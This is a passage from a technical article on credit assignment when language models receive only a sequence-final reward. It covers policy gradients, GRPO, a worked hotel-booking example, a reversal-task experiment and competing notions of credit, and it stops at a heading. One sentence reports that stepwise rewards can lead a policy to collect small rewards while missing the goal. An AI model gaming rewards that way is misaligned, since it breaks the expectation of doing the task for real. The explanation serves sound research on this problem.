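# Credit assignment when a generated sequence is rewarded only at its end, and whether people can mark the parts that mattered

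## How a model generates an output step by step and is rewarded at the end

Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each of many actions contributed to a result. It arises throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. A language model makes hundreds or thousands of small choices when it writes a translation, a database query or a travel plan, but during training it often receives only one score, for the finished text. Such outputs are structured, meaning that their parts depend on one another. For example, a query with one wrong column name may return nothing, even if the rest is correct. Researchers have built algorithms that estimate how much each part contributed to the score, and have also tried asking human judges to mark the words, sentences or steps behind their rating.

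The term "credit assignment" is older than language models. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1961 article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, who observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Minsky was thinking of games such as chess and checkers, and of writing computer programs. He considered giving each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit, but thought this would work only if the decisions were more or less independent.

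Richard Sutton later used the phrase in the title of his thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). "Temporal" means that the decisions form a sequence in time. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that the word distinguishes this problem from assigning credit to parameters inside a neural network or among several cooperating agents. Text generation poses the temporal problem because the model makes its choices one after another and is rewarded only after the last.

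### Generation as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

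Reinforcement learning has a standard description for processes of this kind, the Markov decision process, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) is one of many works that fit text generation into it. The description needs a state (the situation at a given moment), an action, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the state and the action at step $t$ as

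$$s_t = (x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. So the state is the prompt plus what the model has written, and the action is the next token. The rule of change is trivial: the next state is the old text with one token added, and chance plays no part in that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Here the property holds by construction, because the state already contains the entire text.

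The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of a complete output:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, written $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$. The word can also mean a sampled completion of a partly written text. Long rollouts almost never repeat. Even if a policy gave every token it chose a probability of 0.9, a particular output of 500 tokens would have a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

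The reward is where text generation differs from many other uses of the framework. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score of the complete output. The reward for a single action is then

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ completes the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a sequence-final reward, every token except the last receives a reward of zero, and the last receives the score for the whole output. Reinforcement learning often applies a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future, and *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) includes this factor in its general objective. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an output of 500 tokens, the first token would be credited with less than one percent of the final score. Han and Hu do not discount, and *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating values during language-model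 training, also sets $\gamma = 1$, so the score counts in full at every position.

This description has to be looser for models that act as agents, browsing the web or running code. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats each whole turn of such a model as one action. The web page or program then returns a response, which can be random, and the model observes only part of the environment's state. A single written output is easier to reason about because the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling.

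### Value and advantage

Two quantities describe how things stand in the middle of an output. The value of a state is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid s,\ \text{the policy } \pi \text{ writes the rest}\right],$$

the reward to expect from a partial output if the current policy finishes it. (The general definition adds up all future rewards, but here there is only one to add.) If the score can only be 0 or 1, the value is simply the chance of success from that point. *Reinforcement learning*, the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, introduces the idea with tic-tac-toe: the value of a board is the player's probability of winning from it, 1 for a board with three Xs in a row when the player has the Xs, and 0 for a lost one.

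The value of a partial text depends on both the text and the policy that continues it. A half-finished proof may be free of errors and still have a low value because the current policy rarely completes it. The same proof would have a higher value under a stronger policy.

To judge an action, fix it and let the policy continue. That gives the action value,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid s,\ \text{next action } a,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}\right],$$

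and the advantage is the difference

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

how much an action raises or lowers the expected reward, compared with the policy's average choice at that point. Averaged over the policy's own choices the advantage is always zero, so at each point some actions can be better than average only if others are worse.

In text generation, the formula simplifies because appending a token leads to exactly one next state and no reward arrives before the end. The action value of any token before the last is the value of the text with that token added, so the token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If a partial answer has a 60 percent chance of turning out right, and the next token lowers that chance to 30 percent, that token's advantage is −0.3. In practice, these values are not directly available.

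### Where the final score comes from

The easiest way to compute the reward $R(x,y)$ is with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs a set of tests. A check can also give a graded score. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) scores a summary with a textual entailment model, which assesses whether one text follows from another. The end token, or the token at the length limit, receives this score, and every earlier token receives zero.

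A person can also supply the score, by rating the finished output or choosing the better of two. This is a holistic judgement, meaning that it covers the whole output without singling out any part. People can judge qualities that programs can't test, such as tone or usefulness, but training uses far more outputs than people have time to read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deals with the shortage by way of a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs in place of a person. People first compare pairs of outputs written for the same prompt. The reward model then learns to give the preferred output the higher score, usually by fitting

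$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))}},$$

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the first output. Finally the language model trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring each rollout. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten points to every output would fit the comparisons equally well, which means that a reward model's score has no natural zero.

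Zhang credits InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, and its successors with establishing this recipe, for responses of around 500 tokens. The reward model gives one graded score for the entire response. Zhang calls this signal "dense", and it is more informative than a verdict of right or wrong. In Zhang's account, the next phase returned to automatic checks. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that works through problems at length before answering, learned to solve mathematical problems from a reward for correct answers, without a reward model. Outputs have grown far longer, but each attempt still gets one score. DeepSeek-R1's outputs average about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, and Zhang cites a software-engineering agent set-up that used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

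### The policy gradient

Training means adjusting the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ goes up. One cannot simply differentiate the score. The text is a string of discrete symbols and the check or the judge is a black box, so there is no slope leading from the score back to the parameters. The way round is to differentiate the probabilities. For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs, and since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

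$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is again an average over the policy's outputs, so we can estimate it from a few rollouts. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name REINFORCE to a class of algorithms that adjust a network's weights along this gradient.

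Two refinements lead to the form in common use. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which gives one term per action. And one may subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The update pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion to the reward minus the baseline. If the reward is above the baseline, every token in the output becomes more likely in the context where it occurred, and if the reward is below, every token becomes less likely.

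Subtracting $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the output it applies to. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one, so the pushes cancel on average when every output receives the same weight. The baseline does change how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Suppose a judge scores everything between 7 and 9 out of 10. Without a baseline, every sampled output, even a poor one, gets a large push towards higher probability, and only the small differences between the pushes show which outputs are better.

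A common baseline is the average reward of other rollouts for the same prompt. If four rollouts have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the mean of the other three from each reward gives weights of 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Subtracting the mean of all four gives 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. The mean of all four breaks the independence condition because it includes the output's own reward, but Han and Hu show that the two sets of weights differ only by a constant factor (here 3/4), which can be offset by changing the size of the training step. Either baseline is a rough estimate of $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, the value of the bare prompt. Han and Hu also describe the policy gradient as a covariance between the reward and the derivative of the log-probability, so training strengthens whatever tends to occur in outputs that score well, whether or not it affected the score.

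The same gradient has a second form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\right],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token at step $t$, and $A_t$ is that token's advantage.

The two estimates agree when averaged over infinitely many rollouts, but they differ considerably on any actual batch. The version with $R - b$ gives every token in an output the same weight, while the version with the advantage weights each token separately. Sharing one weight makes the estimate much noisier, but that weight can be computed from the score alone. The advantage, as Han and Hu point out, is often hard to estimate, because that would require learning a value for every partial output.

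Both formulas assume that the rollouts come from the policy being trained. Large systems rarely meet this assumption exactly because they generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences give slightly different probabilities even for identical parameters. The usual correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the two probabilities. This helps keep training stable but adds no information about which token contributed to the reward.

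### A booking record with three fields

A very small case makes it possible to work out all these quantities by hand. A customer asks for a hotel room in Lisbon on 3 May, and a policy fills in a booking record with three fields, always in the order city, date, comment. Each field counts as one action, although a real model would spend several tokens on it. There are two options for each:

- city: Lisbon (right) or Porto (wrong)
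- date: 3 May (right) or 5 March (wrong)
- comment: "Thank you" or "Many thanks"

At the start of training, the policy gives each option a probability of 1/2, regardless of what it has already written. When the record is complete, an automatic check returns a reward of 1 if the city and the date are both right, and 0 otherwise. The comment never affects the reward.

There are eight possible records, each with probability 1/8. Two of them earn the reward, the pair with Lisbon and 3 May and either comment. The value of the empty record is therefore

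$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

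## Why one score at the end is hard to learn from

The booking record is an easy problem because one random attempt in four earns the reward, so the policy soon has successes to learn from. Longer outputs are harder for three reasons, which people often group under the word "sparse". Success can be rare, so most rollouts show only what fails. The reward comes only after the model has made all its choices. And every action gets the same signal, including actions that had no effect on the result. A method that fixes one of these problems may not help with the others.

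### Rare success

Suppose the record had 20 fields with two options each, and the check required all 20 to be right. A random policy would succeed on average once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rollouts. A batch of 1,000 rollouts would have about one chance in a thousand of containing a success. In all the other batches, every reward would be zero, so no method of dividing credit would help.

The expected gradient tells the same story. A network produces a number for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a field with two options we can track a single logit $z$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of the right option. Raising $z$ raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. If $n$ fields must all be right and each has probability $p$, the expected reward is the product of the $n$ probabilities, and its slope with respect to one field's logit is

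$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}} \quad \text{when } p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The slope is 1/8 with two fields and about one two-millionth with 20. Similarly, *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves that the policy gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser, if the discount factor is below one and the derivatives of the log-probabilities are bounded.

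A better starting policy helps far more here than any rule for dividing credit. If the policy got each of the 20 fields right with probability 0.9, it would complete about 12 percent of records correctly. Language models usually succeed some of the time when reinforcement learning starts, because they have already trained on large amounts of text and worked examples. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in the paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) solved 46.8 percent of the competition problems in the MATH test set before its reinforcement learning began.

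### Late reward

Delay by itself does less harm than one might expect. If a model makes one real choice and then writes 100 tokens that it could not have written differently, those tokens have probability 1. The gradient of their log-probabilities is zero, so they add nothing to the policy gradient. Without discounting, the policy gradient is therefore the same as if the score had arrived right after the choice.

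Delay causes trouble when the policy makes real choices between the actions that determine the reward and the reward itself. In the booking record, the city and the date determine the reward, but the check runs only after the comment is written. If it ran right after the date, an algorithm could leave the comment out of the update, since an action can't affect a reward that the policy has already received. Because the check runs later, the comment remains a possible cause.

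Waiting for the final score also wastes computation. A policy that writes Porto in the first field has already failed, but it still has to fill in the other two fields before it receives a score of zero. The delay makes it harder to train a value network, a second model that predicts the final score from a partial output. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as one reason for not using one, because usually only the last token receives a score, but the network's predictions have to be accurate at every token.

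### One signal for every action

The booking record is small enough for us to calculate exactly what a shared signal does. With the baseline $b = 1/4$, the value of the empty record, the policy gradient gives a successful record a weight of $R - b = 3/4$ and a failed one a weight of $-1/4$.

Give each field its own logit: for Lisbon, for 3 May and for "Thank you". At probability 1/2, the log-probability of the sampled option has slope $+1/2$ in that logit if the policy chose the tracked option, and $-1/2$ if it chose the other one. Each rollout therefore pushes each logit by the weight times plus or minus one half:

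| Record | Share of rollouts | Weight | Push on Lisbon | Push on 3 May | Push on "Thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, 3 May | 1/4 | 3/4 | +3/8 | +3/8 | +3/8 or −3/8 |
| Lisbon, 5 March | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 or −1/8 |
| Porto, 3 May | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 or −1/8 |
| Porto, 5 March | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 or −1/8 |
| Average | | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The updates are correct on average. The expected gradient is 1/8 on the city's logit, which matches the slope worked out above, and zero on the comment. But in half of all rollouts, the update makes a correct choice less likely. When the policy writes Porto and 3 May, the update makes 3 May less likely, although the date was right. When it writes Lisbon and 5 March, the update makes Lisbon less likely, although the city was right.

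The comment, which never matters, gets a push from every rollout. These pushes have mean zero and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\right) \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{64}.$$

Without the baseline the variance would be 4/64, so even the best baseline removes only a quarter of it. Each additional irrelevant field adds another 3/64 to the gradient's total variance without adding any signal.

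If each field really had its own separate logit, the comment's noise would stay in the comment and leave the city alone. A neural network is different because the same parameters help to produce every token. Take the extreme case of one parameter that raises the city's logit and the logits of $k$ irrelevant fields by equal amounts. Its expected gradient is still 1/8, all of it from the city. Its variance per rollout is 2/64 from the city plus $3k/64$ from the rest. Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so the typical error shrinks to the size of the signal when

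$$N = 2 + 3k.$$

That takes two rollouts with no irrelevant fields, five with one, and 302 with 100. Real networks fall between this case and fully separate logits.

Weighting each field by its exact advantage would remove this noise. The comment's advantage is always zero, so it would get no push, no matter how many such fields the record had. Every rollout would push the city's logit by exactly 1/8, since choosing Lisbon raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2 and choosing Porto lowers it to 0. However, this weighting requires knowing those values, which is difficult.

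Averaging more rollouts does not help if the average contains almost no signal. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that this can happen when a model has to learn a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. With a final reward, the expected gradient is nearly the same whichever function the model is supposed to learn, so it cannot separate relevant positions from irrelevant ones.

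A variant of the booking record shows how that can happen. Suppose the check required only that the greeting and the sign-off be in the same language, English or Portuguese, and the policy chose the language of each at random. A greeting in either language would succeed half the time, and so would a sign-off. The expected gradient on both fields is therefore zero, as it is for a field that never matters, even though the two fields together determine whether the record passes. In practice, a small chance preference for one language would break the tie, but training would start slowly.

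### GRPO and uniform credit

The algorithm that made this shared signal standard for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

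and uses this number as the advantage of every token in output $i$. The group mean serves as the baseline. Two further terms keep training stable: one limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model. Neither depends on which tokens contributed to the reward.

GRPO saves compute and memory by doing without a value network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in earlier work with human feedback, trains one alongside the policy, and it is typically about as large as the policy. But GRPO needs more rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares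 with the other outputs sampled for the same prompt.

Four booking records with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have weights of 3/4 for the success and −1/4 for each failure. Dividing these weights by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.43, gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. In the successful record, the city, the date and the comment all get 1.73. The division also magnifies rare successes. A single success among 64 outputs would have an advantage of about 7.9, and every token in it would get that value, whether useful or not.

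If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group gives no learning signal. *VeriGate* (2026) uses this point to argue for scoring individual steps. With four random booking records, all the rewards are equal about a third of the time, nearly always because all four records have failed. With 20 binary fields, this would happen in almost every group, so GRPO does not solve the problem of rare success.

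*DeepSeekMath* states that a reward at the end of each output may not be sufficient or efficient for complex mathematics, and describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step. Reinforcement learning raised its model's accuracy on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. Because the paper presents both ways of scoring, that gain does not show whether one final score is enough.

### An experiment with reward only at the end

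In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested several algorithms on a task with a simple goal that is hard to reach by chance. A small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads a sequence of binary tokens and must write it in reverse. It receives a reward only if the whole sequence is correct. Kaddour varied the length from 7 to 10 tokens and, at the end of training, measured the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake.

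The paper's own method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO), samples eight outputs per prompt and standardises their rewards as GRPO does. It then sets a target probability for each output relative to the others, by multiplying its old probability by the exponential of its standardised reward, and trains the policy to match those targets. If one of eight equally probable outputs succeeds, its target share rises from 1/8 to about 3/4. Once the policy matches the targets, these outputs no longer change it.

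The comparison included GRPO with and without a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the rollouts, PPO, and a recent method called DG that gives extra weight to improbable successes. With the same number of prompts for each method, the error rates were:

| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
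| GRPO without the penalty | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| PPO | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | over 95% |
| DG | 33.8% | 58.8% | over 95% | over 95% |

TPO and GRPO use eight rollouts per prompt while PPO and DG use one, so Kaddour ran a second comparison with equal numbers of rollouts. TPO again had the lowest error at every length. Its error rose from 1.8 percent at 7 tokens to 19.0 percent at 10, while GRPO's rose from 9.6 to 48.7 percent. TPO's error at 10 tokens had been only 7.4 percent in the first comparison, although the paper describes the same number of rollouts for it in both, so small differences between results deserve little weight. The increase in the other methods' error at longer lengths is much too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

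The rarity of success probably explains much of this task's difficulty, although Kaddour calls the task the hardest test of credit assignment in the paper. A random policy gets 7 binary tokens right once in 128 attempts and 10 tokens right once in 1,024. With 800 rollouts per training step, an untrained model can expect about six successes per step with 7 tokens and fewer than one with 10. The number of tokens sharing the signal grows only from 7 to 10, and every one of them matters, unlike the comment in the booking record.

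TPO, like GRPO, gives one score to a whole sequence and doesn't identify which token was wrong, so its advantage comes from making better use of the few successes it finds. When Kaddour kept the same rollouts and scores but switched to an ordinary weighted policy gradient, the error at 10 tokens exceeded 99 percent. A model can therefore fail to learn from a final score because of how the update uses it, and a different update can help without dividing credit among the tokens any better.

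In the paper's experiments with 8-token sequences and 32 rollouts per prompt, about 90 percent of groups contained no success at the start of training. Discarding those groups raised GRPO's error from 6.3 to 29.7 percent. Kaddour's explanation is that the algorithm goes over each batch several times, and on the later passes the groups without a success steady training by keeping the policy near its starting point.

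As the group grew from 4 rollouts to 64, TPO's error fell from 8.9 to 0.36 percent. GRPO's fell from 19.4 percent with 4 rollouts to 4.4 percent with 32, then rose slightly to 5.6 percent with 64. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, and they also give each success a larger weight, so these results don't show how much each effect contributed to the lower error.

### Whether many rollouts are enough

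Some of the best-known progress in language models came from this kind of reward, despite the unpromising arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from a check on its final answers, using GRPO. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on another reasoning model, cites DeepSeek-R1's success as showing that policy-gradient methods, and GRPO in particular, can improve reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 learned even though it writes tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so the shared signal must be less of a handicap than the arithmetic suggests.

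It did learn, because the noise averages out over many rollouts, and an automatic check can score as many rollouts as the available compute can generate. The noise is also smaller than one would expect from the number of tokens. In the booking record, the variance of the comment's push is $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$ times $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 0.5$. If the policy wrote "Thank you" with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, the variance would be about 25 times smaller. A trained language model gives many of its tokens a probability near 1, such as the second half of a word or the closing bracket of a formula, so an answer of 20,000 tokens may contain far fewer that add much noise.

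*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers evidence that training has little to change. It reports that the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from a small share of tokens, which are predictable from how uncertain the original model was at each point. It also tests whether a small set of added parameters can reproduce the trained model's behaviour, and concludes that the correction is simple enough for this to work. These results make it less surprising that a signal as crude as a single final score can suffice. But they also mean that most of the tokens receiving the signal didn't need it, so someone who favours finer credit could cite them too.

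A final check on the answer measures the desired result directly, while rewards at every step may not. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, notes that such stepwise rewards are much easier to learn from but do not necessarily lead to a better policy, because the policy may learn behaviour that collects the small rewards and misses the goal.

The main argument against relying on more rollouts is that attempts can be long, so sampling many of them takes a lot of compute. Zhang's survey puts typical answers to grade-school mathematics problems at 200 to 800 tokens and answers to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. An agent repairing software may take 20 to 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and one operating a desktop computer may use up to a million. In a software set-up that Zhang cites, each attempt takes roughly 131,000 tokens, so 64 attempts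 at one task would take about 8.4 million, compared with 32,000 for 64 answers of 500 tokens each.

Each attempt by an agent requires not only tokens but also a fresh environment, such as a clean copy of a code base or a new browser session, and Zhang reports that setting one up can take from seconds to minutes. For a written answer, the equivalent step is loading the prompt again, which takes almost no time. Long tasks also mix decisive actions with routine ones. If an agent calls the wrong tool on its third turn and does everything else sensibly, uniform credit penalises dozens of reasonable actions along with the mistake.

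Zhang also describes experiments in which uniform credit failed for agents. In experiments with the ArCHer system, standard PPO with a reward for the whole episode did not learn an effective policy over several turns, while a method that first assigned credit to turns did. In the RAGEN project, agents trained on a single final reward ended up repeating the same safe actions, a failure called the "echo trap". Zhang treats RAGEN's result as evidence of one way training can fail, not as a general law about length.

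That caution matters because Zhang's survey also includes the much stronger estimate that, with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than with a single turn. Zhang later writes that no universal multiplier depends on length alone. The booking record supports the later statement. With separate logits, adding irrelevant fields leaves the city's ratio unchanged, while with a fully shared parameter the noise grows in step with the number of fields. How much length worsens the ratio therefore depends on how far the actions share parameters and how uncertain the policy is at each action.

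Both sides can accept that rollouts with a final reward usually push the policy in the right direction on average, and that more of them reduce the noise. They disagree about whether, for the same amount of computation, another complete rollout improves the gradient more than better knowledge of which actions in the existing rollouts mattered. Finer credit also takes computation, since one has to train a value network or resample the output from many intermediate points. Zhang finds no paper that answers the question systematically, and conjectures that extra rollouts may help more on short reasoning tasks and finer credit on long tasks with many turns. Testing that would require comparing the two approaches with the same model, data and total computation, and published studies differ too much in all of these for their results to settle the question.

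## What it can mean for a part to deserve credit

Estimating which actions mattered requires first deciding what "mattered" means. Pignatelli and colleagues find broad agreement that credit is the influence of an action on an outcome, but no agreed way to measure it, and they leave open which measure is best. Their example is a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the reward. Every later action is optimal, because no alternative would do better, yet none of them contributes anything. Similarly, the comment "Thank you" in the booking record is as good a choice as any, but it deserves no credit for a successful booking.

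Researchers and judges use at least five notions of credit. Three are numbers calculated from rewards: the advantage, the flip test and the Shapley value. The other two in this list are faults, which depend instead on a standard, and reasons, which depend on what a judge would say.

### Five notions of credit

An action's advantage is the change in value it brings. In the record with Lisbon and 3 May, the city raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2, the date raises it to 1, and the comment leaves it unchanged, so their advantages are 1/4, 1/2 and 0. With Porto, the value drops to 0 and stays there whatever the date, so the advantages are −1/4, 0 and 0. Because each advantage is the change from one value to the next, the advantages in a record always add up to the reward minus the starting value of 1/4.

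The flip test changes one part of the finished output, keeps everything else and compares the rewards:

$$F_i = R(x, y) - R(x, y^{(i)}),$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the output with part $i$ changed. In the correct record, changing the city or the date lowers the reward from 1 to 0, and changing the comment does nothing, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0. They add up to 2, although the record earned a reward of only 1. With Porto and 3 May, correcting the city raises the reward from 0 to 1, which gives −1, 0 and 0.

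Each field has two options, so there is only one way to flip it. For ordinary text, the tester must choose a replacement or delete the part. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, takes its formula from Shapley but in practice uses a flip test by deletion, scoring each worker by the team's reward with that worker minus the reward without it.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, divides the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the parts of an output one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the expected reward changes when each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders. To define it exactly, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the expected reward when the parts in a set $S$ stay as they are and the policy resamples the others. Then

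$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The comment never changes the expected reward, so its Shapley value is zero and only the order of city and date matters. In the correct record, Lisbon raises the expected reward from 1/4 to 1/2 if it comes before the date, and from 1/2 to 1 if it comes after. The average of these gains, 1/4 and 1/2, is 3/8. The same calculation gives 3/8 for the date.

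With Porto and 3 May, the city lowers the expected reward from 1/4 to 0 if it comes first and from 1/2 to 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two changes, −3/8. The date adds 1/4 if it comes first, while the city is still open, and nothing if it comes second, because Porto has already lowered the expected reward to 0. Its value is therefore +1/8. With Porto and 5 March, whichever error comes first lowers the expected reward from 1/4 to 0 and the other changes nothing, so each has a value of −1/8.

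*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to language-model training. The paper explains that the Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, a part that contributes nothing gets nothing, and a part's share of two rewards combined is the sum of its shares of each.

A fault is a part that breaks a standard, whatever its effect on the reward. If the standard is the customer's request, Porto and 5 March are faults wherever they appear. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, make a similar distinction for language-model agents. They call a wrong action a "mistake", and a "decisive error" only if correcting it would turn the failure into a success.

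A reason is the part a judge would cite when asked why an output received its score. A customer who rejects the record with Porto and 5 March might mention only the city, because that was enough to reject it. Another customer might praise the warm "Many thanks", which the automatic check ignores. A reason is therefore specific to one judge and one rating, unlike a fault, which depends only on the standard.

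The table gives the credits in the order city, date, comment:

| Record | Reward | Advantage | Flip test | Shapley value | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, 3 May | 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | none |
| Lisbon, 5 March | 0 | 1/4, −1/2, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | 1/8, −3/8, 0 | date |
| Porto, 3 May | 0 | −1/4, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | −3/8, 1/8, 0 | city |
| Porto, 5 March | 0 | −1/4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −1/8, −1/8, 0 | city, date |

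In the record with Lisbon and 5 March, the city has an advantage of 1/4 even though the booking failed, because Lisbon made success more likely at the time. Its flip score is 0, because nothing good came of it. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue for forward-looking credit, like the advantage, in *SAVOIR*, a method for training models in negotiation and other social conversation. They point out that a well-made proposal can make an agreement possible before any benefit is visible. Credit that only divides up the observed result may miss this.

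### Two errors in one record

The notions disagree most when both the city and the date are wrong. The advantage assigns all the blame to the city, because once Porto is written, no date can make the record correct. The flip test gives zero to both, since correcting either one leaves the other error in place. The Shapley value splits the blame equally. A person who marks faults would mark both.

A zero can mean that a part is correct, that it is irrelevant, or that another error has already determined the result. A reader therefore can't conclude from the flip scores alone that the record had no errors, or from the advantages alone that the date was correct.

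Research on failing agents often uses a version of the flip test in which the steps after the correction can also change. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) corrects one step and then simulates the rest again under the same policies. In the record with two errors, this would change Porto to Lisbon and let the policy write a new date, which would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Under that rule, correcting the city also corrects the date, so the city is the decisive error. The date is not decisive, because correcting it leaves Porto in place.

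So the answer changes from "neither" to "the city" without any change to the record or the check. Simulating the rest again also introduces luck. Suppose the policy takes the record that has Lisbon and 5 March and rewrites it from the city onwards. If it writes Lisbon again, it still gets the date right half the time, so a success would not show that the original city was a mistake.

When several steps qualify as decisive, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the language model searching for the critical step to prefer an earlier step if a later one only repeats or propagates its mistake. Rules like these select one step without establishing that the others are correct. *ReCast* (2026), which also targets the earliest decisive error, says this explicitly about its labels.

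In some training data, everything after the first error also counts as wrong. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM that finds the first error by binary search, then labels all earlier steps valid and all later ones invalid. In the record with Porto and 3 May, this method would label the correct date invalid. This might make sense in a proof, where later lines depend on earlier ones, but a booking's date does not depend on its city.

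### Harder cases

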